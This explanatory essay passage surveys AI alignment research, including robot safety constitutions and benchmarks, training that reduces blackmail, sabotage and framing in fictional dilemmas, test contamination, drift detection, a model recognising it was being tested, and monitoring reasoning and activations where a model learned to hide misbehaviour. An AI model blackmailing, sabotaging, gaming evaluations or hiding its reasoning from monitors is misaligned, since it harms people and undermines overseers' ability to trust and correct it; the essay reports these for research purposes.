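
Real accidents can help people decide which hazards deserve a rule. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. They used AI models to generate undesirable situations from this material and to write rules of conduct for robots, which they call constitutions. An automatic process then amended the rules to add exceptions and other nuances. Decisions made under the best generated constitution matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than decisions made under human-written constitutions or with no constitution.

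Physical evidence does help with values in this case, because people had already judged it. A thermometer shows that a pan reached 200 degrees, while a hospital report shows that somebody touched the pan, sought treatment and was diagnosed with a burn. The target comes from those human judgements, and the physical details show which situations lead to the harm.

The source also limits what the rules can cover. Hospital cases include falls and burns, but rarely humiliation or a breach of privacy, and they leave out people who never reach a hospital. Judgments made under the best constitution still differed from people's judgments about one time in six.

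A robot also has to apply the rules when it acts. Shayegani and colleagues turned safety constraints from Asimov-2.0, a later robot-safety benchmark, into 164 harmful requests. One was to choose an object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it would fly off and injure someone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of these requests when told to answer in words, but only 39.6% when told to answer by marking the image.

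The same benchmark offers some evidence that safety training can extend to new kinds of harm. The fine-tuned Qwen model had seen no examples from Asimov-2.0, yet the rate at which it refused to mark rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. It refused 97.2% of requests that would hurt people, but only 59.0% of those that would damage the robot and 64.0% that would damage property.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

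Rules and examples cannot cover every situation, so some developers try to teach the principles behind them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The experiments in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Further training | Harmful choices |
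|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of declining in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final revision to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The examples in the second row already showed the right action, so the large improvement in the third row came from how the answers explained that action. The advice data was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of dilemmas, and in it the AI only talked to a user, without acting itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test left other misbehaviour largely unchanged.

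Anthropic trains Claude toward a written description of good character, called Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about this constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models developed different values because they had first been trained on documents about different principles. A mistake in the principles could therefore affect a model's values as widely as a good idea would.

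Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the training environments in that experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so they supported the values rather than being neutral. The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test closer to ordinary task training. The researchers trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents in which AIs behaved either well or badly. The copies then received reasoning training, mostly in maths and code, with rewards based on checked answers, and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed as expected. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the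 copy trained on documents about good AIs did not behave consistently better than the one trained on documents about bad ones.

OpenAI's documents described other AIs in fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's described the model's own principles and character, so the two results are compatible. OpenAI also found that scores on every conversation test except blackmail improved during the reasoning training. Checked rewards therefore do not always weaken good behaviour, although this model had not been through safety training and so had less good behaviour to weaken.

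Writing for another Anthropic team in December 2026, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this. Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Most of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools, which the researchers think left a gap when it acted as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

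In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), by contrast, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten alignment problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents knew what to look for.

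### Keeping some tests out of training

Since any of these measures can fail, developers also need to test a model's values repeatedly. They have to keep the tests out of training, or the model may learn to pass them without behaving differently elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

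Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores also makes the winning score an unreliable measure of the chosen version. Suppose 20 versions all truly refuse 80% of harmful requests, and a developer tests each on 100 requests. The highest score will usually be about 87% by chance alone. A developer who picks that version needs to test it on different requests to estimate its true refusal rate.

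The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each version only with the last can miss gradual drift. If each update lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point and an alarm sounds only when the rate drops five points between versions, the alarm will never sound. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the refusal rate could fall by 30 points in just over six days.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by always comparing with the starting model. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of changes in an answer's meaning (0.38), vocabulary (0.12), structure (0.21) and statistical distribution (0.29). The process stops if the index rises above 0.44. This threshold and the weights were set using examples of drift that people had labelled. The tests covered 189 coding, maths and truthfulness tasks. A language model revised its answers up to 20 times in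 response to prompts, which is a milder form of self-improvement than retraining.

The average index stayed below 0.36 for all three kinds of task, but separate checks found 170 rule violations in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. The index measures how much a text has changed, and a lie may change the text very little. Adding "not" to a safety instruction could reverse its meaning while barely affecting the index, whereas turning a short correct answer into a long list could trigger the alarm.

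Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index also cannot detect a problem already present in the starting model. Their stability results call for caution as well, because the paper gives two different figures for the share of tasks that stabilized, 27.5% and 91.5%.

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by an interpretability researcher, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it realised it was being tested. Anthropic has since added measures to make its Petri audits harder to recognise.

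A model's written reasoning may reveal such awareness, but Lindsey expects this reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore developing ways to monitor a model's internal activations. Developers would have to keep those readings out of the reward too, or the model might learn to hide its misbehaviour, as one did in Baker and colleagues' experiment.
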